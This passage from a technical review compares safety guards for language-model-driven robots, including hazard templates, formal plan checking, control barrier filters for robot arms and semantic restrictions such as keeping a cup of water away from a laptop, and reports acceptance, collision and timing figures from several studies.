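1. A language model lists the hazards of the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving.
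2. The software matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote. A template states conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that require an immediate halt.
3. A fixed set of rules accepts the command, rejects it or asks for more information. If a hazard matches no template, the robot doesn't proceed, and the software asks the user to add one.
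4. The solver Z3 checks the plan against the templates, and a monitor checks the same conditions while the robot works.

Obi and colleagues compared the first three steps with other guards on commands that experts had labelled:

| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |

The comparison with RoboGuard is not quite fair, because each method had to judge a command, while RoboGuard is designed to judge a plan. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative. SafeGate and GPT-4o both blocked all 100 unsafe commands, but SafeGate accepted far more of the safe ones, which was the benefit of its templates in this test.

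The language model remains part of the trusted base even with written templates. If the model overlooks a hazard, no template applies, and SafeGate accepts the command by default. But people can review a template once and reuse it, whereas RoboGuard's formulas may change whenever the map does.

Fixed rules are also fast. In Wang and colleagues' test, AgentSpec, a guard that applies fixed rules without calling a language model, added almost no delay and barely affected harmless tasks. But it was the weakest guard tested, with harmful outcomes in 35.6 per cent of episodes. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to check every action, reduced harmful outcomes to 5.8 per cent but blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions.

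Even with correct rules, a language model may fail to repair a plan. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) describes factory robots whose plans a formal tool checks against predefined rules. The language model received a description of each violation, but its revised plans still didn't satisfy all the rules. A plan checker therefore has to reject any plan that still fails, however many times the planner has revised it. In the same study, the average checking time rose from 0.1 seconds in the smallest scenario to 25.46 seconds in the largest.

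Rules can also come from data. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that derives a motion rule from demonstrations and uses it to check plans for a wheeled robot. Such a rule describes how people drove the robot, so it may miss a danger that never arose in the demonstrations.

### Filtering motor commands

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and outputs a short series of arm movements. Since there is no list of commands to check, a monitor has to check the movements.

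Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, do this with a control barrier function, the gradual limit on commands described earlier. Their filter works with an existing model, π0.5, and doesn't retrain it:

1. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supply the state, a three-dimensional grid of free and occupied cells. The software removes the arm itself from the grid.
2. The software calculates a function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles.
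3. The filter evaluates h at points spread over the whole arm. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so that no part of the arm can touch an obstacle unnoticed.
4. Up to 150 times a second, the filter chooses joint speeds that keep the arm close to the model's intended path and satisfy the barrier condition at every point.

To find h, the software solves Poisson's equation,

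∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f,

where f is negative throughout the free space. The solution behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room where every surface stays at zero degrees. It is positive everywhere in the air and falls smoothly to zero at each surface, whatever the shape of the obstacles. Engineers therefore don't have to design a separate function for each scene.

The calculation has to be fast because obstacles can move. With a grid of 1-centimetre cells across the whole workspace, it took 262 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 26 centimetres. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3-centimetre cells for most of the space and 1-centimetre cells around the task, which reduces the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

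When the arm picks something up, the filter adds points around the object and protects it too. A theorem states that neither the arm nor the object will hit anything, provided that:

- the grid includes every obstacle at its full size;
- the arm and the object start clear of obstacles;
- the object doesn't move in the gripper beyond the space allowed for it;
- the motors follow the commanded speeds closely, and some speed within their limits satisfies every condition.

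The second condition is false when the robot grasps the object, because the object is still touching the table. The filter then steers the object towards the safe set, but the guarantee holds only once the object is inside that set.

In 1,600 simulated episodes per method, the team compared the filter with the model alone and with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper:

| Result | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
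|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. The filter can block a movement but can't plan another way to reach the goal, so the arm may stop making progress. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras didn't capture, objects that slipped in the gripper and the simulator's handling of contact. The first two violate conditions of the theorem, and the third can too, because contact can stop the motors from following their commands.

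They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm that put a banana in a bowl. The arm avoided clutter, as well as a person and a ball that kept entering its workspace. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or the failure rate for these demonstrations.

The real arm's filter depends on learned perception in one place. An arm that treats everything as an obstacle can't pick anything up, so an object detector finds the banana and the bowl, and the software removes them from the grid. If the detector mistook a person's hand for the banana, the filter would stop protecting the hand.

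*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a robot arm away from one object, which a vision-language model names as the object to protect. In simulation, the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed this object fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. On a real arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 episodes to 3 in 16. In one simulated condition, the filter protected the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes.

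Agarwal and Raghunathan treat these figures as experimental results, not a guarantee, partly because the filter has no fallback. If no command satisfies all the conditions, the software carries out the model's original command, which may be one the filter should have blocked.

### Hot liquid over a keyboard

A filter that only prevents collisions would let an arm carry a full cup over a keyboard, because the cup touches nothing. The danger depends on what the objects are. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that a guard for a robot with many different tasks may need an equally broad understanding of safety. Engineers cannot list every dangerous combination of objects in a home, which is a strong reason to use a learned model to judge safety.

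*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) starts from the opposite observation, that sensor readings such as laser distances and the robot's position are enough to express many safety rules. Its large model condenses the images and the instruction into a few numbers, and a separate module combines these numbers with the sensor readings to choose the action. A safety proof is feasible because formal tools don't have to analyse the large model, but rules based on laser distances can't distinguish a keyboard from a chopping board.

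In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches. Their software gives a language model the labels of the objects in a scene and of the object in the gripper. For a cup of water near a laptop, the language model returns three restrictions: don't move above the laptop, approach it with caution and don't tilt the cup. The software extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the result as a forbidden region. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper out of that region. If the gripper is holding a dry sponge instead, it may move above the laptop.

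This division of labour is better than relying on either approach alone, because a language model is good at recognising that water and electronics don't mix and a barrier function is good at keeping a gripper out of a region. The guarantee should cover only what the barrier function does. If the language model fails to list the laptop, the filter will enforce all its other restrictions perfectly but won't stop the robot from carrying the cup over the laptop.

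Simple rules can handle some semantic hazards without a learned judge. A fire exit stays in the same place, so a person can mark it on the map once, and a rule can limit how long the robot may stand there. This would also close the gap in the exit formula, because the rule would refer to the robot's measured position. Cups and keyboards can be anywhere, so people can't mark them in advance. A designer could require the arm to keep every cup upright and away from everything except approved surfaces, but this would also block many harmless tasks.

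Where a learned judge is necessary, it should only be able to add restrictions to those based on measurements. It can then still overlook a hazard or block a harmless task, but it can't switch off collision avoidance, as a wrong label can in VLPSA. Added restrictions can still conflict with existing ones. If a person reaches towards an arm holding hot coffee, the only way to avoid the person may be to move over the keyboard. The designer has to decide in advance which restriction to relax, and here it should be the one that protects the keyboard.
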